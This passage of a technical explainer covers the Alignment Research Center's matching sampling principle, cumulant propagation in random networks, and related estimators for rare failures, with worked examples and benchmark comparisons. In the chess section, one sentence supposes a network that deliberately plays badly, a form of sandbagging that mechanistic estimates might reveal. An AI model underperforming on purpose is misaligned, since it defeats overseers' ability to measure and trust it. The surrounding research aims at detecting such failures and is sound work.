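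ARC still expects to beat sampling on trained networks. Simple sampling gains nothing from structure, so an estimator that matches it when there is little structure to use should beat it when there is a lot, as in the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions. ARC acknowledges that this is a hope. It does not follow from the MSP, which an estimator could satisfy without ever beating sampling.

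Matching sampling is almost useless for rare failures. If a network fails on a small fraction p of inputs, the variance of the checker's output is about p, so the allowed squared error is about ε² × p. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of p², which is within that limit whenever p is less than ε². With a budget of a million runs, ε² is 10⁻⁶, so 0 is an acceptable answer whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻⁷. Telling these apart takes the extra accuracy that ARC hopes for but the principle doesn't require.

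### What the conditions take for granted

Without the word "mechanistic", the MSP would be true but uninteresting, because sampling satisfies the other conditions on average. The conjecture's substance therefore depends entirely on an undefined term. ARC considers the statement formal enough to guide research, but it is hard to see how an outsider could refute it, because ARC can always attribute a failure to advice that nobody has found yet.

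Winer offers another way to think about the term, besides the rule against generalising from what one has seen. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) account, he describes mechanistic analysis as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. No single neuron can be deceptive, but an analysis that took the neurons one at a time would miss deception that arises from how they interact. The pieces therefore have to be both simple and *subjectively uncorrelated*, meaning that a clever gambler with limited computing power who learned the value of one piece would not change any bets on the others. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms of this kind. Winer suspects that this property is much weaker than the rule against generalising.

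Little evidence supports the part of the MSP about advice. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which someone identifies structure and an estimator uses it. He thinks finding good toy examples would be a big advance, and continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.

The principle also assumes that someone can specify the input distribution, whereas the inputs to a commercial chatbot are known only through examples. Winer thinks the same approach can often work here if one has some prior idea of what the distribution looks like. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and we want to know how often an input exceeds 2. Counting such inputs among T examples gives a squared error of about 0.022/T. Using the examples to estimate the mean, and then calculating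 the answer from the bell curve, gives about 0.003/T, so this method needs less than a seventh as many examples for the same accuracy. ARC has done little concrete work on harder cases.

### Advice that nobody can check

The MSP guarantees only that some π leads G to good estimates. It doesn't require G to check that π is true, so if π describes structure that the network doesn't have, G may use it anyway and return a bad estimate.

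ARC argues that the train-and-explain version doesn't need verification, because a solution would already guarantee that the advice from its explaining algorithm is accurate on average over training runs. Verification may also be impossible. For example, a training algorithm could try a great many settings of θ and keep one whose average output happens to be far higher than its structure would suggest. An explaining algorithm that has followed the search can report this in π, but it can't give a short proof, so G has to use the report without verifying it.

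This is in tension with the rule that π should describe structure and leave out chance. ARC refines the rule so that π may include an oddity if it results from how θ was selected, but not if it arose by chance. ARC also applies this refined rule to the main version, which has no training process and where θ may be whatever an all-knowing adversary would choose.

ARC has considered a version with verifiable advice, in which G gets |θ| times as long to run, where |θ| is the length of θ. To see why, suppose that θ has k bits and that each of the 2ᵏ settings gives a completely different random function. The most extreme average among them lies about √(1.4k) standard deviations from the expected value, which is 12 standard deviations for k = 100. The squared error of the default guess is then about 140 times its usual size. To correct for this without trusting a claim about how someone chose θ,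 G needs a number of extra runs proportional to k. For a model with a trillion parameters, G would need at least a trillion times as much compute as sampling, and ARC doesn't expect anyone to have that much.

The case for unverified advice is reasonable as long as the advice comes from the explaining algorithm that the guarantee covers. It doesn't extend to advice from an untrusted source or from a search that rewards reassuring estimates.

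### Cleverer ways to sample

The MSP compares mechanistic estimates with the simplest kind of sampling. One reader of ARC's post suggested calling this "simple Monte Carlo" instead of "random sampling", because more sophisticated sampling methods give less variable estimates. *Importance sampling*, for example, draws more inputs from the regions that matter and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a network fails on one input in a million, and all the failures lie in a region that contains one input in 10,000, so that one input in 100 fails there. An importance sampler can draw only from that region and divide the failure rate it finds by 10,000. With 1,000 runs, its typical error is about 30 per cent of the true rate, while simple sampling would almost always find no failures.

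ARC answered that clever samplers do better by exploiting structure, which a mechanistic estimator can exploit too. It also gave an argument that the MSP, if true, nearly covers them already:

1. Take any sampler that uses random bits r to produce an estimate of the average output of M_θ that is correct on average.
2. Treat the whole sampler as a new network M′, with r as its input and the estimate as its output.
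3. The average output of M′ is the number we want, and its variance is the sampler's expected squared error.
4. Apply the MSP to M′ with ε = 1. There should be a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as the sampler's, in about the time that the sampler takes.

The same trick almost removes ε from the principle. We can require only that G match a single run, and apply this requirement to a network M′ that runs M_θ on m inputs and averages the results. M′ has 1/m the variance of M_θ and takes m times as long to run, so matching one run of M′ amounts to matching m runs of M_θ.

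Both arguments have the same gap. The MSP allows a different estimator for each architecture, and each sampler or value of m counts as a new architecture. A single estimator would have to cover the whole family of architectures to beat all samplers or to work at every budget. ARC therefore says only that these results almost follow.

ARC's reply makes the conjecture more ambitious, but it is not evidence that the conjecture is true. In the experiments Hilton describes on transformers with one to four layers, methods that used the model's internals beat simple sampling but lost to importance sampling. The reply also does not refute the reader's point that the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not the method involves sampling.

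### One estimator for every program

The MSP applies to any architecture, including a *universal Turing machine*, a simple formal model of a computer that can run any program. Here θ is the program, and the machine stops it after a million steps so that running time isn't an issue. If the principle holds, a single estimator G can handle every such program, given advice no longer than a constant multiple of the program's length. A solution for this case would extend to all other architectures, with a higher step limit where necessary, because one can rewrite any network as a program only slightly longer than its list of parameters.

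Another version has no advice, so θ is empty, and the context c is a randomly chosen program. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so an estimator can be accurate on average while being wrong about the interesting ones. This becomes harder as ε shrinks. A particular 50-bit program has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so G can make large errors on it only until the permitted average error falls to around that level. G must therefore approach the right answer for every program as its budget grows.

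G could eventually satisfy the inequality by running every possible input, but a program with 100 input bits would need about 10³⁰ runs, and the inequality has to hold long before then. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks such a G would probably have to search systematically for structure by itself, and calls the claim "arguably bold".

An estimator that works for random programs might also help with the full MSP. One tentative plan is to use as advice a much shorter program that quickly reconstructs θ. If structure is what makes this compression possible, a fully compressed program should have no structure left, so the estimator might work for it too.

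### Chess results without the games

A reader of *returning to arc* asked what success would look like for a chess-playing network. Christiano replied that a mechanistic explanation should let us predict how often one chess program beats another from a given position by analysing the rules of chess and how both programs work. Under the MSP, each game is one run. Playing 10,000 games typically gives the win rate to within half a percentage point, and the principle would require a mechanistic estimate to be as accurate with similar compute. Christiano expects the estimate to need strictly less compute than playing the games.

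The prediction needs an explanation of each player. Gradient descent would have to find the explanation for a neural network, and a person would have to write the one for a hand-written program, which Christiano conjectures is not much harder than designing the program. If a network sometimes deliberately played badly, the estimated chance of winning would drop in those games, although the explanation wouldn't state that the network was doing this. None of this is possible yet. Christiano says that ARC can't fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and he expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model, except that its inputs are better defined.

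In August 2026 Christiano also made a stronger claim, which he calls a "bold conjecture": for all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with additional compute than the best empirical method does. The earlier standard was only to match simple sampling. ARC believes the conjecture but has not proved it, and Christiano gives no formal version. Taken literally, it seems to fail for the circuit with 1,024 relevant cases. Between 32 and 512 runs, the squared error of sampling falls by a factor of sixteen, while the mechanistic estimate's falls only by about half because it was so much smaller to begin with. Christiano may mean that mechanistic estimates are more accurate for the same compute, which does hold in that example. Even a sampler that used the ten relevant bits to avoid repeating cases would have twice the mechanistic estimate's squared error at 512 runs.

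## Carrying activation statistics through a random network

Every neural network starts with random weights and gains structure only through training. The Alignment Research Center compares its programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each training step as the inductive step. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a solution to part of the base case, a method for wide MLPs called **cumulant propagation**. It passes an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer and uses the mean in the last description as its estimate.

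### A small case by hand

A network with two inputs shows how the method works and where its error comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussians. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which are also standard Gaussians, with correlation 1/√2, or about 0.707. The next layer computes u = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and the output is ReLU(u). We want the average output.

The ReLU of a standard Gaussian has a mean of 1/√(2π) = 0.3989 and a mean square of 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.3989² = 0.3408. The mean of u is therefore 0, and its variance is

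2 × (0.3408 − C),

where C is the covariance of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). If u were Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average output would be 0.3989σ.

The crudest estimate ignores the covariance. With C = 0, the variance of u is 0.6817, σ is 0.8257, and the estimate is **0.329**.

For a better one, we calculate C. Two standard Gaussians with correlation cos θ satisfy

E[ReLU(z₁) × ReLU(z₂)] = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π).

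Here θ = π/4, which gives 0.3777. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.1592, leaves C = 0.2185. The variance of u falls to 0.2446, σ to 0.4946, and the estimate to **0.197**.

This example also has an exact answer. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, z₁ − z₂ equals u − u′, where u′ is the value u would have if both z's changed sign. The terms u and −u′ never have opposite signs, so |z₁ − z₂| = |u| + |u′|. Flipped inputs are as likely as the originals, so |u| and |u′| have the same average, which is half the average of |z₁ − z₂|. By symmetry, half of the average of |u| comes from positive values of u, so the average output is a quarter of the average of |z₁ − z₂|. Since z₁ − z₂ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.7654, the average of its absolute value is 0.6107, and the average output is **0.153**.

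A single run of the network has a variance of 0.099. The first estimate is only as accurate as averaging three runs. The second is off by 0.0446, and its squared error of 0.0020 matches the expected squared error from averaging about 50 runs.

The second calculation uses the correct mean and variance of u, so its remaining error comes entirely from the shape of the distribution. When z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time, u is exactly 0. u must therefore take large values more often than a bell curve with the same variance, and a distribution of this shape has a smaller average size than the bell curve.

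### Earlier covariance propagation

The two estimates correspond to two older methods. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output in 1999. Later researchers passed both statistics from layer to layer but ignored covariances. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) added a series for the covariance that works for any activation function whose average over a Gaussian has a known formula.

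Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, replaced the series with closed formulas for ReLU and several other functions. Their method gives the exact mean and variance for any network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, because the inputs to the activation functions are Gaussian in that case. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) also derives exact results for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

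With a second hidden layer, the error can be arbitrarily large. In Kuang and Lin's example, a first neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a second outputs a constant α if the first exceeds 3. The second neuron never fires, but a Gaussian with the first neuron's mean and variance (both 1) exceeds 3 about 2.3 per cent of the time, so the second neuron's average output is estimated as 0.023α instead of 0.

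Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply numbers. They assumed a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance matrix, and because without further information one cannot tell in which direction the true distribution departs from it. They found that tracking covariances often gave much more reasonable estimates than tracking means alone, but they could not justify this formally.

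*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to particular networks, including trained ones. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, means and covariances captured most of what the internal layers did. Higher-order correlations mattered mainly in the first layer, which extracts them from the data. The paper's implementation and error analysis focused on means and covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order and worked out how the error depends on the order and the network's width.

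### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

The **cumulants** of a set of random variables are defined through the averages of their products. To find the average of a product, split its factors into groups in every possible way, multiply the cumulants of the groups in each split, and add up the results. For one, two and three variables this gives

E[X] = κ[X]

E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X,Y]

E[XYZ] = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y,Z] + κ[Y]κ[X,Z] + κ[Z]κ[X,Y] + κ[X,Y,Z].

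The first-order cumulant is the mean, and the second-order cumulant is the covariance of X and Y (or the variance, if X and Y are the same). Each higher cumulant is the part of the variables' average product that the lower ones don't account for. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero. A cumulant is also zero if its variables fall into two groups that are independent of each other. Setting an unknown cumulant to zero is therefore a form of the presumption of independence.

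The second tool is a way of writing the activation function as a sum of polynomials. A Taylor series would not do, because it describes a function near a single point and ReLU has a corner at 0. A **Hermite expansion** instead fits the function over a whole bell curve. It uses the polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, chosen so that the product of any two different ones averages zero over a standard Gaussian. For ReLU it begins

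ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

Truncating the Hermite expansion at any degree gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree, measured by mean squared error under the Gaussian. The kth polynomial is multiplied by cₖ/k!, where cₖ is the *Hermite coefficient*. For smooth functions, cₖ is the average of the function's kth derivative. The coefficient c₀ is the average output, and for ReLU c₁ is the probability that the neuron's input is positive. Each neuron needs its own expansion, using a Gaussian with the mean and variance of that neuron's input.

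With these tools we can improve the estimate of 0.197. The third cumulant of u is zero, because swapping z₁ and z₂ changes the sign of u. The fourth is about 0.138. The average of ReLU(u) is then roughly

c₀ + c₄ × κ₄/4! = 0.197 − 3.30 × 0.138/24 = 0.178.

The correction removes somewhat less than half the error, and the new estimate is as accurate as about 150 runs. More terms would capture finer details of the shape. In a wide network, a typical neuron adds up hundreds of inputs instead of two. By the central limit theorem, the sum is much closer to a Gaussian, so the higher cumulants start out small.

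### One layer at a time

Wu and colleagues study MLPs with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the activations at about the same size from layer to layer. The user picks a maximum order K, and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to that order. When K = 2, it works as follows, for an activation function f:

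1. Start with the input distribution. All the means are 0, and the covariance matrix Σ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. *Linear step.* Multiply by the weights W. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. *Activation step, means.* Replace each neuron's mean by the average of f(Y), where Y is a Gaussian with that neuron's mean and variance.
4. *Activation step, variances.* Replace each variance by the average of f(Y)² minus the square of the average of f(Y).
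5. *Activation step, covariances.* Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the coefficient c₁ of the first and the c₁ of the second.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every hidden layer. Then multiply the means by the last weight matrix and return the result.

For ReLU, the average in step 3 is μΦ(μ/σ) + σg(μ/σ), where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation. Here g(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x.

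The linear step is exact at every order. A third-order cumulant of the new layer, for example, is a sum over all triples of old neurons:

κ[Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ] = Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ Wₖᵧ κ[Xₐ, Xᵦ, Xᵧ], summed over a, β and γ.

All the approximation happens in the activation step. Step 5 keeps only the first term of the covariance series that Wright and colleagues derived. If two Gaussian inputs have covariance S, and their neurons have Hermite coefficients cₖ and dₖ, the series is

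Cov(f(Z₁), f(Z₂)) = c₁d₁S + c₂d₂S²/2! + c₃d₃S³/3! + …

In the two-neuron example, the terms are 0.1768, 0.0398, 0, 0.0017 and so on, and they add up to the exact covariance of 0.2185. Using only the first term would have given an estimate of 0.229 instead of 0.197. But the correlation in that example, 0.707, is unusually strong. Two neurons in a wide random layer of n neurons usually have a correlation of about 1/√n. At width 256 that is 0.06, and the second term is only 2 per cent of the first. Wu and colleagues therefore expect Kuang and Lin's exact covariances to make hardly any difference in their setting.

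When K = 3, the algorithm also has to update the cumulant of every three neurons. The largest terms are

κ[f(Z₁), f(Z₂), f(Z₃)] ≈ c₁d₁e₁ κ[Z₁, Z₂, Z₃] + c₁d₂e₁ S₁₂S₂₃ + two similar terms,

where c, d and e are the coefficients of the three neurons and S₁₂ is the covariance of the first two inputs. The first term carries forward a three-way dependence that already exists. The second creates a new one, even from Gaussian inputs, when neuron 2 is correlated with both of the others and f is curved. The two similar terms put neuron 1 or neuron 3 in the middle.

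Wu and colleagues derive a general formula of this kind for cumulants of every order. Each term corresponds to a diagram that connects all the neurons through the cumulants of their inputs. For a function like ReLU, the sum has infinitely many terms, so the algorithm drops the diagrams whose contribution shrinks fast enough as the network gets wider.

### Two corrections for repeated neurons

Which terms are safe to drop depends on the typical sizes of the cumulants. Wu and colleagues prove the following limits for the numbers that enter an activation function, on average over random weights:

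| Cumulant | Squared size, at most of order |
|---|---|
| Mean or variance of a neuron | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/n |
| Third order | 1/n² |
| Fourth order, neurons in pairs (i, i, j, j) | 1/n² |
| Fourth order, otherwise | 1/n³ |

The algorithm can ignore any cumulant whose squared size is at most of order 1/nᴷ and still achieve a mean squared error of that order. Tracking every cumulant up to order K is almost enough, but it fails for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once.

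In the activation step, keeping only the first term of the covariance series gives inaccurate variances. The series converges quickly for two different neurons because their correlation is small, but a variance is a neuron's covariance with itself, where the correlation is always 1. For a ReLU with standard Gaussian input, the terms are 0.25, 0.080, 0, 0.007 and so on, and they sum to 0.341. Keeping only the first would make every such variance 27 per cent too low at any network width.

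The remedy is to expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. Step 4 above does this for variances by averaging f(Y)² directly. For a third-order cumulant with a repeated neuron, the algorithm uses the identity

κ[X, X, Y] = Cov(X², Y) − 2E[X] Cov(X, Y).

The right-hand side contains only covariances between different neurons, so the short series is accurate again. Wu and colleagues call cumulants of powers, such as Cov(X², Y), **power cumulants**. The algorithm calculates these first, then converts them into ordinary cumulants.

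The other failure affects only odd K. If K = 1, the algorithm tracks the means, but the variances are of order 1, which is too large to ignore. If K = 3, it can ignore most fourth-order cumulants, but not those with neurons in pairs, because their squared size is 1/n² and the target is 1/n³. A random weight matrix mixes the neurons so evenly that a single number, the **full trace**, is enough to account for the missing terms. For K = 3, the full trace is the sum of κ[Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ] over all i and j. For K = 1, it is the sum of the variances, and the algorithm estimates the variance of each neuron's input in the next layer as the average variance in the current layer times the sum of the squares of that neuron's incoming weights.

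Wu and colleagues checked that the corrections were necessary by removing both. In networks with four hidden layers, the error of the full algorithm fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as the theory predicts. Without the corrections, the error stopped falling as the width increased, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. The general method had existed since 2022, but the Alignment Research Center says its researchers found these details only because they had made beating random sampling their goal.

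### The augmented and factorised versions

The amount of computation in the basic algorithm grows quickly with K. At width 256 there are 16.8 million third-order cumulants, or 2.8 million if one counts each set of neurons once. Passing all the cumulants of order K through a weight matrix takes on the order of nᴷ⁺¹ operations at width n.

When K = 3, the **augmented** version replaces the full trace with a table that has an entry for every pair of neurons j and k, the sum of κ[Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ] over i. This table has only n² entries, so it takes little extra computation compared with the third-order cumulants. As the width grows, the error shrinks at the same rate as in the unaugmented version, but it is smaller by a constant factor.

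The **factorised** version gives the same answer as the basic one and does so with less work. The new third-order cumulants come largely from products such as S₁₂S₂₃, and a sum of products doesn't need to be multiplied out. The algorithm stores three matrices A, B and C and represents the cumulants as

κ[Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ] = Σₘ Aᵢₘ Bⱼₘ Cₖₘ, averaged over the orderings of i, j and k.

The method applies the weights by multiplying each of the three matrices by W, without writing out the full table. This reduces the computation in the linear step from order n⁴ to order n³. But every layer adds 6n columns to each matrix, so later layers take more work than earlier ones and the total computation grows with the square of the depth.

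The next table gives the largest term in the FLOP count for a ReLU network. One forward pass takes about 2n²L FLOPs.

| K | Basic | Factorised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4n²L | the same |
| 2 | 7n³L | the same |
| 3 | 2.3n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | 1.25n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

With K = 1, the estimate takes about as much computation as two runs, and with K = 2 at width 256, as much as several hundred. For K = 3 with the same width and four hidden layers, factorising reduces the computation about fivefold, but it can increase the computation in a deep, narrow network. One can also combine the two modifications, though for K = 3 the augmented form more than doubles the main computation of the factorised one.

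### What Wu and colleagues proved

Both of the main theorems concern networks of a fixed depth L as the width n grows. The activation functions are polynomials, the inputs are standard Gaussians, and the weights are random as described above. The tolerance ε may depend on n but must not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. Under these conditions there is an estimator whose mean squared error, averaged over the random weights, is of order ε² for each output, and

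- the basic version takes time of order **n²/ε²**;
- the factorised version takes time of order **n/ε²**, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n².

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, so it takes time of order n²/ε². Under the first theorem, cumulant propagation matches this time, and under the second it is faster by a factor of n.

The gap between the theorems arises because K has to be a whole number. If the target error is exactly 1/nᴷ, the basic version takes time nᴷ⁺¹ and sampling takes nᴷ⁺², so the basic version is n times faster. But a slightly stricter target requires K + 1, which multiplies the basic version's running time by n and removes the advantage. The factorised version takes only nᴷ when K is at least 3, so it is still n times faster than sampling even when K has to increase by one. The condition on ε² restricts the second theorem to fairly accurate estimates,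 which a sampler could match only with on the order of n² runs, or 65,536 at width 256.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. It first shows that the true cumulants are as small as the table of sizes requires. The main step is to show that the sum, over all neurons, of a product of cumulants linked through shared neurons grows no faster than n. The proof then shows that the errors from dropping terms stay within order 1/nᴷ, in mean square, from one layer to the next.

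Neither theorem covers the ReLU networks in the main experiments, because ReLU is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend both results to general activation functions. The theorems also leave unspecified the constants that depend on depth and K, and they don't give the width at which the advantage appears, which has to be found by experiment.

### Measured against sampling

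Wu and colleagues tested all four versions on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They varied K from 1 to 4 and used five random seeds for each configuration. To get the true averages, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples, far more than any of the estimators' compute budgets would have allowed. They divided each mean squared error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N runs has a normalized error of exactly 1/N.

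At width 256, the results depended heavily on depth:

- With 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. A sampler would have needed about a thousand times as much compute to be as accurate.
- With 4 hidden layers, the factor was around 10 to 100, and a little more in some cases. The best versions stayed ahead of sampling over budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude.
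- With 8 hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4.

The algorithms also performed poorly at low widths, especially in deep networks, and a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse. One would expect this from a series in powers of 1/n with constants that grow with K, because the later terms need not be smaller than the earlier ones when n is small.

Simple sampling is a weak baseline, so the comparison with quasi-Monte Carlo is useful. Quasi-Monte Carlo, with scrambled Sobol sequences as its evenly spaced points, improved on simple sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did in the shallower networks. The experiments did not include samplers that exploit the structure of a particular network.

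Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and tanh. The tanh networks needed an added constant, or *bias*, at each neuron, because otherwise the average output would be zero by symmetry. The Hermite coefficients for these functions have no convenient formula, so the program approximated each one-dimensional integral using 100 chosen points. Wu and colleagues concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic. The flaw is small, since each integral involves only one neuron and a formula or series could presumably replace the points.

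The same paper reports that the advantage over sampling is larger for probabilities of rare events. It also reports that gradient descent on the estimates can train a small network, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

All these comparisons count FLOPs, and the method generally does less well relative to sampling when they are compared by running time. On Nvidia's B200 processors, it still beat sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it often loses. Most of its running time is spent on a small fraction of the operations, which the program carries out inefficiently in plain Python.

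The program also repeats work that the FLOP counts leave out. A cumulant is the same whatever the order of its neurons, but the code calculates it for every ordering. Wu and colleagues adjusted the counts to exclude this repetition, which divides the largest term by 6.4 for the basic version with K = 4. They expect better code to close most of the gap between FLOPs and running time. That is plausible, because sampling consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, for which engineers have optimised hardware and software for years. Until someone writes that code, the thousandfold advantage applies only to FLOPs, not to running time.

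Depth is a more basic limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and in their experiments it grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ in deep networks. On that basis, going from 4 to 8 hidden layers with K = 4 multiplies the error by 16 and the compute for the factorised version by about 4. Sampling needs only twice the compute for the same error, so cumulant propagation becomes about 32 times less efficient relative to sampling. A wider network would restore the advantage, but for any fixed width, sampling is more efficient once the network is deep enough.

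Wu and colleagues believe that a method without samples can avoid this growth in error, but they have not found one. They also do not know whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling as depth increases without limit, or for a narrow network as the tolerance shrinks to zero. ARC offers at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements to its algorithms for random MLPs through a public contest with AIcrowd.

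## Choosing what to keep: other random problems and deep networks

Cumulant propagation is an example of a **deduction–projection estimator**, which splits a long calculation into steps and alternates between two operations. *Deduction* carries out one step exactly, and usually makes the description of the intermediate result more complicated. *Projection* then simplifies the description so it doesn't grow exponentially over many steps. All the error comes from the projections, so the accuracy depends on what the estimator discards.

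The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives a general rule for this choice. It applies to averages of the form

E[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)],

where F is a simple function, x is the random input, and c₁ to cₖ are random values that the estimator receives. Nothing in these problems is trained, so the estimator needs no advice. It multiplies in one factor at a time and keeps a simplified version of the product so far.

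### Keeping what the rest of the calculation will use

Let g(x) be the product of the factors processed so far and f(x) the product of the remaining factors. To estimate the average of f(x)g(x), the estimator replaces g with a simpler function g̃, called a *sketch*. The average of f(x)g̃(x) must be close to that of f(x)g(x), but g̃ need not resemble g everywhere. The estimator has not yet processed f, but it can use the known distribution of f to choose a sketch that works well on average.

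**Mechanistic L² sketching** makes the choice as follows (L² refers to measuring a function's size by its average square):

1. Compute the *kernel* K(x, y), the average of f(x)f(y) over random draws of the remaining factors. It measures how far the values of f at two inputs tend to go together.
2. Find the kernel's *eigenfunctions*. These are basic patterns φ, uncorrelated with one another and each with an average square of 1, into which one can split any function. The *eigenvalue* of a pattern is the expected square of the average of f(x)φ(x), so it measures how much the remaining calculation typically depends on that pattern.
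3. Split g into these patterns, keep the ones with the largest eigenvalues, and drop the rest.

If g contains an amount a of a pattern with eigenvalue λ, dropping that pattern adds a²λ to the expected squared error. Dropping a large part of g therefore adds almost no error if later factors hardly respond to that part.

A short calculation shows why this can compete with sampling. The eigenvalues add up to the average of f², so after the r largest, the next is at most that average divided by r + 1. The squared error from one projection is then at most

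(average of f²) × (average of g²) ÷ (r + 1),

which is about what one would expect from r random inputs. Keeping r numbers can thus do the work of r samples, provided that updating them takes no longer than running the samples. Someone has to find the eigenfunctions and a fast way to project onto them for each new problem. ARC has generally managed this only where F and the distributions are highly symmetrical.

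### Random halfspaces

A *halfspace* is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. Let c₁ to cₖ be random directions in n dimensions, and let x be Gaussian. The problem is to find the probability that cᵢ · x ≥ 0 for every i, or equivalently that k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are all active at once. Each condition holds half the time, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ.

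A random halfspace contains both x and y with probability ½ − θ/(2π), where θ is the angle between them. With m halfspaces left to process, the kernel is this probability raised to the power m. The kernel depends only on the angle, so its eigenfunctions can be grouped by degree (constants, linear functions, quadratic functions and so on). When n is much larger than m, the low-degree eigenfunctions have the largest eigenvalues.

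The simplest useful estimator keeps only the constant and linear parts, so it describes the product so far as a + b · x, where a is a number and b is a list of n numbers. For a new direction c of length 1, multiplying by the halfspace and projecting gives

a′ = a/2 + 0.399 (b · c)

b′ = b/2 + 0.399 a c.

The constant 0.399 is again the average ReLU output for a standard Gaussian. Suppose there are three directions, each at 60 degrees to the other two, so that cᵢ · cⱼ = 0.5:

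1. Before any halfspace, a = 1 and b = 0.
2. After the first, a = 0.5 and b = 0.399c₁.
3. After the second, a = 0.25 + 0.080 = 0.330 and b = 0.199c₁ + 0.199c₂.
4. After the third, a = 0.165 + 0.080 = **0.244**.

The exact answer is 0.25, whereas assuming independence gives 0.125. Sampling would need about 6,000 inputs to match this method's accuracy, and each of the method's updates takes about as much arithmetic as testing two or three inputs.

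The quadratic part would not have helped here. A halfspace function is ½ plus a function that changes sign when x does, so with one halfspace left, every quadratic pattern has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. With more halfspaces left, quadratic and higher patterns start to matter, and there are about n²/2 quadratic patterns alone. Problems with many halfspaces therefore need a much longer description.

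### Counting solutions and computing permanents

*#3-SAT* is the problem of counting the settings of n true-or-false variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. A random clause rules out an eighth of all settings, so if we treat the clauses as independent, we estimate that a fraction (7/8)ᵏ of settings satisfies all k clauses.

The natural patterns here are products of variables, written as +1 and −1, and they can again be sorted by degree. For example, if the clauses "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₄ or x₅" are treated as independent, the estimated fraction of assignments that satisfy both is 49/64, or 0.766. The true fraction is 25/32, or 0.781, because the shared variable makes the clauses tend to hold together. If the second clause had "not x₁" instead, the true fraction would be 0.75. Keeping the constant and the single-variable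 patterns gives both true fractions exactly. Clauses that share two or three variables, or chains of clauses that link up in a loop, involve higher-degree patterns.

ARC has two algorithms for random #3-SAT. One comes from a general framework for symmetric random functions, which also covers halfspaces. The other, by Winer, simulates random walks. It works for functions that contain only a few patterns, of any size, as long as their signs are random. On both halfspaces and #3-SAT, ARC's algorithms roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

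ARC's algorithm lags further behind sampling on permanents, and the symmetry of this problem doesn't quite fit the framework. Here x is a random choice of one entry from each row and column of a grid of random 0s and 1s. If the entries are random +1s and −1s instead, the problem becomes trivial, because any two of the n! products of chosen entries are uncorrelated. The estimate 0 then has an expected squared error of 1/n!, and a sampler would need about 3.6 million runs to match it on a 10 × 10 grid.

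Later mechanistic estimators slightly beat sampling on some problems, rather than only matching it. Hilton and colleagues considered the *cumulative squared error*, which adds up an estimator's squared errors over ever larger budgets. For sampling, this sum is infinite because V/N summed over every N grows without bound. They found mechanistic estimators with a finite sum, which is a logarithmic speedup, for random clause-satisfaction problems and for certain calculations with random tensors (many-dimensional grids of numbers).

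They had hoped that such a speedup was always possible, because this would have let them replace "mechanistic" with a purely formal goal that AI systems could search for directly. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC checked in the proof-checker Lean, and the general conjecture is now very likely false. ARC regards this as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which does not require beating sampling. The work had taken about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues call that a strategic mistake, since it was predictable that AI systems would soon be good at formal problems of this kind.

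### A contest on deep networks

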